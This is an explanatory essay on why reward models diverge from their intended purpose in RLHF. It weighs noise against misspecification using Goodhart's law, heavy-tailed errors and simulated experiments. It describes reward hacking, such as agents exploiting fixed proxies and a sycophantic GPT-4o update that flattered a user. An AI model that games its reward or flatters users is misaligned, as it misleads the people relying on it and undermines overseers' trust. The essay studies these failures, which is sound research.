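# Noise or Misspecification: Diagnosing Why a Reward Model and Its Purpose Diverge

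## Reward models and two kinds of error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers train it on judgements, usually of the form "this answer is better than that one", and then adjust the other system so that its outputs score higher. The method spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that contributed much to the success of ChatGPT. The method is appealing because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Most people can pick the better of two answers even if they can't define quality in a formula or write the better answer themselves.

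The score is only a proxy for the target reward, which is what the designers want but cannot observe directly. Training therefore raises the proxy reward instead. At first, the two tend to rise together. Then the proxy reward keeps rising while the target reward levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration.

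A reward model might favour flattery for at least two reasons. The people who supplied the judgements may not have liked flattery, but their comparisons were too few or too careless, so the model learned to reward it by mistake. In that case, the model is a noisy measurement of the right thing. Or those people may have liked flattery and the model learned their preference correctly, which makes it an accurate measurement of the wrong thing. Collecting more of the same judgements would correct the first error but not the second.

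### From comparisons to a score

In the usual procedure a rater reads a prompt and two outputs and picks one. To turn many such picks into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each output y has a hidden strength r(y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two outputs of equal strength each win half the time. An output with a one-point lead wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a two-point lead wins 88%. The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single number. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

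The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for rater error. It gives the weaker output some chance of being preferred, and a higher chance when the two are close. With enough comparisons these errors cancel out, but only if they roughly follow the form the formula assumes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 can therefore mean different things on different prompts, and an error in a reward model is always an error about how outputs to the same prompt compare. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, further argue that a reward model need only put outputs in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward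 will do.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards from human raters, AI judges and verifiers. AI judges are language models that replace the human rater, and verifiers are programs or models that mark an output right or wrong. A verifier makes a false positive error when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative error when it rejects a right one. Whatever the source, the paper defines the gap for each output as the target reward minus the proxy reward. In practice nobody can compute this gap, because the target reward is unavailable. Experimenters therefore use a trusted scorer, called the gold reward, in place of the target.

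### Raising the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a finished reward model. It draws n outputs from a language model for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model. The model under training, or policy, is for this purpose a probability distribution over outputs. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left to run freely, this can end in repeated text, switches of language or strings of special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the quantity to maximize becomes

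E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, π the policy, π_ref the starting model, and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over outputs y that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy often produces outputs that the starting model rarely would. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty.

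The optimal policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If one output scores β higher than another, its odds against the other are e (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference policy. A bonus of β has this effect whether or not the output deserves it. The exponential also limits Sun and Shen's claim about order, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy trained under a KL penalty also depends on how far apart they are.

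Best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the starting model, because keeping only the highest-scoring output shifts the distribution of outputs. Researchers commonly give it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can be wrong by any amount. If the starting model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. This possible error matters for any graph that plots reward against KL divergence, as measured curves of overoptimization generally do.

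### Noise and misspecification

Suppose a laboratory could repeat its whole labelling effort with the same instructions, pool of raters, method of choosing prompts and outputs, and reward model design. The runs would differ only by chance, in which raters took part, which pairs they saw, how attentive they were, and the random starting point of training. The laboratory trains a new reward model on each new set of labels until it has a hundred models, including the original. It then takes an output that the original model overrated and scores it with all the others.

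If the overrating disappears on average, it was noise. If all hundred models overrate the output, and would still do so with unlimited labels gathered and fitted in the same way, it is misspecification. In symbols, and with all scores on a common scale, the k-th reward model gives

r_k(y) = r*(y) + b(y) + ε_k(y),

where r* is the target reward, b(y) is an error that every copy repeats and ε_k(y) is an error that averages to zero over copies.

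Redrawing the labels is a slightly different experiment from enlarging the dataset. A hundred reward models trained on a thousand comparisons each may all miss the same fine distinction, then all learn it when trained on a million. The errors that retrained copies share therefore include some that more data would remove, which makes it harder to diagnose the cause of an error from agreement among an ensemble of reward models.

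The word "noise" easily misleads here, because a trained reward model is a fixed function that gives the same output the same score every time, error included. Noise in a reward model describes where an error came from, not how it behaves afterwards. Reinforcement learning can keep optimizing for an accidental bonus throughout training, just as it can for a bonus that every rater would endorse. Repeating the measurement, as one would repeat a ruler reading, requires retraining the model. The exception is an AI judge that writes out its verdict by random sampling, which can vary from call to call, so asking it again does help.

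The literature uses these terms more loosely. Wang and colleagues speak of reward misspecification whenever the proxy does not preserve the target reward's ordering, a definition that includes random labelling errors. Lambert contrasts overoptimization with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy truly improves on a metric that "was never quite right". Lambert's possible sources of failure include estimation error, in which the reward model itself overfits its labels, and he calls it an open research question which source produces the symptoms. Overoptimization is therefore not proof of misspecification, since a policy can overoptimize a reward model whose only fault is that it overfitted.

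### Where persistent error enters

Error that survives retraining can come from the labels. Raters may reward length, a confident tone or agreement with their own opinions. They may also apply a sensible standard that differs from the one the designers intended. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" when the designers meant something else will give consistent labels for the wrong quality.

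Misspecification can also come from the form of the reward model. Bradley–Terry gives every output one number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It can also represent two groups of raters with opposite preferences only as a compromise between them. Wang and colleagues describe the reward as a compression that maps different behaviours to the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same. Even with perfect raters, a model too small or too simple to tell the two apart will confuse them again after every retraining.

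The last source of error is the choice of outputs to label. The pairs that raters see may come from the current policy, an earlier version of it, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers. The reward model has to extrapolate on outputs unlike those it was trained on, which causes coverage error. Optimization makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be far from anything a rater has read. If the laboratory keeps labelling the same kind of output, more labels may not fix this, however many it collects. Coverage error can fall on either side of the thought experiment, because retrained copies may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction or each in a different one. Labels on the right outputs could correct the error in either case.

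Errors need different repairs depending on where they enter (new instructions or raters, a different model, or different outputs to label). Finding that an error persists is therefore only part of the diagnosis, which must also identify where the error entered.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists distinguished these two kinds of error long before reward models existed. They call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) liken reliability to statistical precision and validity to the absence of bias. In one of their examples, ruler readings of a person's height vary, but their average converges on the true height if the ruler is unbiased. On dating sites, both men and women exaggerate their height, men by more, and averaging over more profiles does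 not remove the exaggeration.

Two of their other cases show how different the faults look in use. A scoring system for teachers gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which looks like a failure of reliability. Several American health programmes were meant to find the patients who most needed care, but predicted the cost of care instead. Such a prediction can be perfectly repeatable, but it went wrong because Black patients had lower costs than other patients with the same needs. In one of these models, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

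In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to AI judges, including those that supply rewards in training. They treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. They find that research has mostly examined whether judges are consistent across repeated runs or small changes in the prompt, and has left validity relatively unexplored. Consistency is easier to test because it doesn't require knowing the correct judgments.

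Data from Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that erratic raters can produce misspecification as well as noise. They looked for cases in which one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings of chatbot replies, about 20% of such pairs differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale, and one annotator gave an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That looks like pure noise. But in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the erratic annotators also leaned in one direction, with the less consistent half rating content 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

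Part of that link may be mechanical, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering yields a better reward model. Still, if the lean is real, new labels from the same pool of annotators would reproduce it. Individual ratings would be erratic and their average would still be wrong, which counts as misspecification under the test of redrawing the labels.

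### Two proxies that look alike

A small calculation shows how hard it is to tell the faults apart from outside. Suppose the quality of outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Proxy A scores an output as its quality plus a random error of variance 1, drawn afresh for every output and every retrained copy. Proxy B scores it as its quality plus a bonus for length, also normal with variance 1, that is unrelated to quality and the same in every retrained copy.

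Proxies A and B each have a correlation of 0.71 with quality. When a perfect scorer chooses the best of 16 outputs, the winner's quality averages 1.77. With normal distributions, choosing by a proxy multiplies this average by the proxy's correlation with quality, so the winner's quality averages 1.25 under both A and B. The winner's score averages 2.50 under either proxy, half of it quality and half error. Someone who saw only the winners' scores and quality could not tell A from B.

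Averaging four retrained copies of each model distinguishes A from B. A's error variance drops to a quarter, its correlation with quality rises to 0.89, and the quality of its winner rises to 1.58. B does not change, because all four copies add the same bonus. Making all 16 outputs equally long instead turns B into a perfect scorer but leaves the quality of A's winner at 1.25.

| | Perfect scorer | Proxy A (random error) | Proxy B (length bonus) |
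|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with quality | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Score of the winner, best of 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Quality of the winner | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Score of the same winner under a retrained copy | 1.77 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Quality of the winner, average of four copies | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| Quality of the winner, all outputs equally long | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

These results do not depend on best-of-n. Under a KL penalty, a policy reaches a quality gain of 1.25 at the same KL divergence with either proxy. At that divergence, averaging four copies of the proxy again raises the gain to 1.58 for A but leaves it at 1.25 for B.

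Real reward models presumably contain both errors. If random error and length bonus each had variance one half, a single copy would still give a gain of 1.25, and averaging copies could not raise it above 1.44. An improvement after averaging therefore shows that some noise was present, but not that noise was the larger error.

### The four Goodhart effects

Writers on overoptimization often start from Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands an earlier list by Garrabrant and separates four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, either because the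 fitted relation was too simple or because the relation itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limits. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, like the breeders in the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India who raised cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

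Regressional Goodhart does not correspond neatly to noise, nor the other three kinds to misspecification. In the regressional case, "noise" means variation across outputs that is unrelated to the goal, whether or not that variation would return in a retrained copy. Proxy B is a pure example of regressional Goodhart, yet it contains no noise in the sense of the retraining test. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for such a case when they note that an additional cause of the metric, unrelated to the goal, can simply make the regressional effect worse.

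Extremal Goodhart corresponds fairly well to coverage error, and to a reward model too simple for its task. Causal Goodhart would apply if long answers had earned good ratings because careful writers tend to write more, and a policy then learned to pad its answers. Whether adversarial Goodhart applies is debatable, because it depends on whether a policy under training counts as another agent. Manheim and Garrabrant include agents whose goals the regulator has itself altered with an incentive, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to Garrabrant's list, describes the adversarial category as useful but far broader than the others and worth dividing further.

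The more serious complaint in that reply is that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law at all. If the only problem is that proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated, the proxy is a middling measure both before and after anyone optimizes it. Under both A and B, expected quality is half the score at every level, and a larger n always brings better outputs, though the gains shrink. Selection exaggerates the score without making the outputs worse. Quality falls only if there is a further problem, such as random error with heavier tails than quality has, or a rewarded feature that does harm in excess.

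## The view that optimization selects for noise

Suppose a reward model is unbiased, so it overrates some outputs and underrates others only by chance. The output with the highest score will still tend to be worse than its score suggests, because it probably came first partly through luck. On this view, the gap that opens between proxy reward and target reward during optimization is mostly a selection effect, and it would appear even if the raters valued exactly what the designers want.

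### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts encountered this problem long before reward models. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

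The curse weakens as the options move apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction*, traced the mistake to their simulation. When neighbouring options differ by 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of 3, it falls to 0.07. Best-of-n sampling makes the same kind of choice, with outputs as the options and proxy rewards as the estimates. A language model often gives several answers of about equal quality, which is when luck affects the choice most.

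Selection can also let through harmful changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that test proposed changes and keep those that appear to help. Suppose each change does harm of size e, and the test has a normal error with standard deviation e. About 16% of these changes pass. The average error among them is 1.53e, so they appear to improve the system by about 0.53e while making it worse by e.

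Misspecification alone can also produce the winner's curse, so a disappointing winner is not proof of noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which an analyst fits a straight line to outcomes from randomly assigned treatments. The line is accurate over most of the range, but it predicts the best outcome at the very end, where the true outcome is zero. Splitting the sample does not help, because the error comes from the model's linear form rather than from sampling noise.

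### How much of the gain is real

The noise view does make a precise prediction about the size of the gap. Let T be the target reward of an output, X the error and P = T + X the proxy reward. Assume that T and X are independent and normal, with mean zero across the starting model's outputs to one prompt, and define

λ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(X)).

The covariance of T − λP with P is Var(T) − λ(Var(T) + Var(X)), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so T − λP averages zero whatever the value of P. It follows that

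E[T | P = p] = λp.

An output with a score of p is worth λp on average. If the error has a quarter of the target's variance, λ is 0.8 and a fifth of any apparent gain is noise. But λ is always positive, so a higher score still means a better output on average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) proved this formula and showed that it also holds approximately when the error is small and bounded but not normal. They noted that if nothing else were wrong, the gold reward would have to keep rising with the proxy reward. In their experiments it peaked and fell. They concluded that either the noise violated the assumptions or something else was happening, and thought the main cause was the reward model failing on unfamiliar outputs.

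*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model to relate a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it orders correctly, to the results of optimizing against it. Under these assumptions, a reward model that orders a fraction a of random pairs correctly has λ = sin²(π(a − ½)). At 65% accuracy, only about 21% of the winner's apparent gain is real. At 75% accuracy half of it is, and at 90% about nine tenths. Errors in the test labels would make measured accuracy, and therefore this estimate of λ, too low. An unbiased reward model of ordinary accuracy should therefore show a large gap between proxy and target. Only a gap larger than λ implies, or a fall in the target reward, would establish a further fault.

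Under a KL penalty, independent noise does even less damage. The optimal policy's exponential factor, exp(P/β), splits into exp(T/β) · exp(X/β), where P is the proxy reward, T is the target reward and X is the noise. Because T and X are independent, the second factor does not change the distribution of T. The policy therefore reaches the same average target reward as one trained on T alone with the same β, and the noise only adds to its KL divergence. This assumes that exp(X/β) has a finite average, which is not true of every error.

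### Heavy-tailed errors

An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually reflects both a good output and a large positive error, since an extreme value of either one alone would be rarer. A very high score is more likely to come from a single enormous error when errors are heavy-tailed.

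Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that proxy reward can grow without limit under a KL penalty while the target reward barely increases. Suppose the proxy rewards of the starting model's outputs have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean. Then for any number M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting model below ε. If the target reward has a light tail, a policy that close to the starting model has at most slightly more target reward than the starting model.

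One builds such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t. Those outputs then contribute at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/Pr(P > t)), and with a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. For example, if the starting model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, it exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. Raising that rate to once in a thousand increases the average score by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of 0.02. If the scores were normal with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

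The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, in which case the target reward could still rise. A bounded reward would rule out the problem.

Heavy tails also matter when someone keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target reward eventually returns to its starting level. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a small error follows a power law. Before selection, the proxy and target have a correlation of 0.99999. As the threshold rises, average quality climbs, drops sharply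 and ends where it began. If the error is instead exponential, which is on the border between light and heavy tails, average quality levels off.

Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. In nearly all their cases, the target's standard deviation was twice the error's. With normal errors, the target reward kept rising. With log-normal or Student-t errors, which have heavy tails, it rose and then declined, which shows that independent noise can produce overoptimization. In five of the six heavy-tailed cases, the target reward peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples.

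In a further experiment, they trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, by reinforcement learning. They treated an existing reward model as the target and formed the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The outputs were readable at first but later consisted mostly of "the", with proxy rewards above a billion, even though the training adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near 0.5. The bonus was a fixed rule that any retrained copy would share, so it was misspecification, not noise. How heavy an error's tail is and whether the error persists across retraining are separate properties, and a collapse like this is evidence only about the tail.

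### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

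Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method developed for attacking language models. The best string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but not certain, and no search can cover every possible string. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports using artificially heavy-tailed rewards in its experiments because common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But optimization leads away from familiar outputs. The tail can also differ between prompts, as *Best-of-Tails* (2026) assumes when it adjusts the strength of optimization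 for each prompt, so a histogram that pools prompts could hide the ones with heavy tails.

### A floor under independent noise

However heavy its tail, an independent error cannot push the average target reward below its starting level. Best-of-n, selection above a threshold and the optimal policy under a KL penalty all multiply an output's starting probability by a weight w(P). This weight averages 1 and never decreases as the score rises. The resulting change in average target reward is

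E[T · w(P)] − E[T] = Cov(T, w(P)).

Let g(t) be the average weight of outputs whose target reward is t. The error has the same distribution at every t, so a higher t shifts all the scores upwards and g never decreases. If T′ is an independent copy of T, then

Cov(T, w(P)) = Cov(T, g(T)) = ½ E[(T − T′)(g(T) − g(T′))] ≥ 0,

because the two differences never have opposite signs.

Independent noise can therefore explain a fall from a peak but not a fall below the starting point. Best-of-n tests this most cleanly, because reinforcement learning only approximates the optimal policy and can damage a language model in ways unrelated to the reward.

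The proof works whenever better outputs are at least as likely as worse ones to exceed any given score, which is a weaker condition than full independence. If best-of-n lowers average target reward below its starting value, there must be some score that worse outputs exceed more often than better ones do.

Noise can also make selection push quality below its starting level, if the noise is larger on bad outputs. Suppose half the outputs have quality 1 and always score 1. The other half have quality 0, and each retrained copy of the reward model independently scores each of them 2 or −2 with equal probability. Each output's score is right on average, but a bad output that scores 2 beats every good one. The average quality of the winner therefore falls from 0.5 for a single output to 0.31 for the best of 4 and 0.01 for the best of 16. Averaging enough retrained copies would correct the scores,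 so the error counts as noise under the retraining test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more extreme version, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality. Because its tail is thicker for worse outputs, selection drives the target reward down without limit. A fall below the starting level therefore rules out noise that is unrelated to quality, but not all noise.

### Are the errors independent?

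Any proxy can be written as the target plus an error, but this model also assumes that the error is independent of the target, which critics consider implausible. If a score were unrelated to the target T, its error would have a covariance of −Var(T) with T. A verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 can err only by scoring wrong outputs too high or right ones too low, so its errors cannot be independent of correctness unless it makes none. Critics also point out that a proxy may track quality well on ordinary outputs but not on unusual ones. For example, a skilled judge usually recognizes a good proposal but may misjudge one written to manipulate the judge.

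Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice". Their theorem about policies with unlimited proxy reward does not require independence, but their guarantees of good outcomes under light-tailed errors do. They also show that it is not enough for the error to have mean zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation 2 for outputs with quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. Hard selection then favors outputs with quality between −1 and 1. If the error were equally large everywhere, quality would rise without limit. Removing the error from the best outputs makes the result worse because error no longer raises any of their scores.

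Kwa and colleagues use the same concession to explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce a fall, and open reward models look light-tailed, so the errors probably depend on the target, perhaps because outputs with large errors have features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also allow that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, may have had heavier tails, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models. Their preferred explanation keeps selection as the mechanism but drops the claim that the error is unrelated to quality, which was the strongest part of the noise view.

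Dependence alone does not produce a peak either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows normal errors to have a covariance c with the target. The factor λ becomes (Var(T) + c) / (Var(T) + Var(X) + 2c), which is positive whenever the target varies more than the error. The target reward then rises steadily, as before. But in the paper's heavy-tailed example, the largest errors tend to fall on the worst outputs, and selection drives the target reward to its minimum. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler example of why the pattern of errors matters more than their size. Adding the same constant to every score makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking, and therefore the best-of-n choice, unchanged.

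### What the noise view predicts

If noise is the main cause of divergence, more labels should shrink the error variance and bring λ closer to 1, narrowing the gap at any strength of optimization. The gold reward may still rise and then fall if the errors have heavy tails, but under best-of-n it should not fall below its starting level unless the noise is worse on bad outputs.

If optimization selects for noise, separately trained reward models should disagree about the winners. If their errors are independent, a second model's score for the first model's winner is an unbiased estimate of that winner's target reward. Under the normal model, the winner should lose a share 1 − λ of its apparent gain when the second model scores it. Raters whose judgements were not used to train the reward model should find about the same loss, but they should still prefer the optimized outputs to the starting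 ones. If the second model gives the winner the same high score but the raters judge it less favourably, independent noise cannot explain the gap.

If this view is right, random mistakes added to a verifier should slow learning without reversing it, as long as the verifier still accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones. Causal tests, which change one feature of an output and hold its quality fixed, should show no consistent effect on the score. For example, extra length might raise the score under one retrained reward model and lower it under the next, with an average effect near zero.

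## The view that the reward measures the wrong thing

The rival explanation is that raters, or designers who write a reward by hand, leave out or misweight something important. Chance errors are minor on this view, and more labels of the same kind only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to a contract, which can never cover every situation. It urges researchers to see misspecification as fundamental and "not merely the result of poor engineering".

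### Missing attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which leaving anything out of a proxy is eventually ruinous. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each, but the proxy depends on only J < L of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once the world reaches its limit, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

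Their first theorem is that if optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute has reached its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, and score higher. An agent that maximizes the proxy will make this trade even when it gives up a great deal of the omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the counted one.

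That need not be a disaster if the floor is tolerable. Unlimited losses require two more conditions in the model. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of a counted attribute adds less value, requires giving up more of the others, or both.

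Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, the proxy is revenue plus engagement, and the sum of the four squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. If the optimizer raises revenue and engagement equally by lowering the other two equally, the figures change as follows.

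| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy contains no noise, yet utility rises, peaks and ends below its starting level. A reward model fitted to a million judgements of revenue and engagement would lead to the last row more reliably than one fitted to a thousand. If utility had started at 12, though, even the fully optimized system would have been an improvement.

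Omitting attributes from the proxy can push average target reward below its starting level, which the last section showed independent noise cannot do. Because the attributes share a limit, the omitted ones fall as the proxy rises, so the error is no longer independent of quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the agent could hold every omitted attribute constant, utility would rise by exactly as much as a suitable proxy. The harm therefore comes from the trade-off, and the argument is only as strong as the reasons for expecting one. For example, an answer of fixed length must divide its words between reassurance and warnings, but an accurate answer need not be less polite.

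### Nine misspecified rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the idea on simulated tasks and distinguished three faults. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative weights. In ontological misspecification, it uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. In scope misspecification, it measures only part of the domain, as when a city monitors its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

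They wrote nine proxies for four environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing. They then trained agents of increasing size on each proxy. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell? | Sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
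| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
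| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The speed proxy shows how a sudden drop happens. Small agents controlling cars on a slip road learned to merge while only slightly disturbing traffic on the main road. Larger agents stopped their cars before the merge. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but average commute time also rose because the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

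Each of these proxies is a fixed formula, so labelling noise cannot explain the falls in true reward. Misspecification alone can produce overoptimization, sometimes with little warning. A good correlation between proxy and true reward does not give much protection. Pan and colleagues found that true reward fell even where the two had a strong positive correlation on the agents' own behaviour, and only the speed proxy had a negative one.

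The evidence is still mixed, since four of the nine proxies did no harm as agents grew. The insulin result also depends on whose goal counts as true. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but a doctor might well prefer the proxy.

Misweighting looks like the mildest fault in the table, with the true reward falling in one case out of four, but this may be partly due to the choice of tasks and the use of agent size to measure capability. Longer training on the Riverraid misweighting eventually lowered the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) later constructed a case in which a very small misweighting has severe effects. The proxy gives a large reward M for reaching the real goal and a small one for a state that is merely useful on the way there. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state,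 which lowers its average reward. Staying in the useful state earns a higher average, M/20, so the best policy under the proxy stays there and never reaches the goal.

### How labels carry the fault

A learned reward model gets its faults from raters as well as designers. Sycophancy, the problem with the 2025 GPT-4o update, is an obvious example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) excludes noise by assuming that the laboratory knows exactly how often raters would prefer any given answer to any other, as if it had unlimited labels, and that the reward model can fit any set of scores.

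Take a prompt x in which the user states a false belief. Some answers agree with the belief and others correct it. A mixed pair contains one of each, y₁ agreeing and y₀ correcting. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer over mixed pairs from the starting model:

B(x) = E[log(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁))].

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a comparison equal the difference between the two scores. So if raters' preferences fit that model, B(x) is exactly the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If B(x) is positive, the learned reward favours agreement, and mild optimization makes the policy more sycophantic. If preferences fit only approximately, the conclusion still holds as long as B(x) is large enough relative to the fitting error.

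A small leaning among raters can have a large effect on the policy. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on every mixed pair, B(x) is log 1.5, or 0.41. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5⁵, or 7.6. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would then agree with it 65% of the time.

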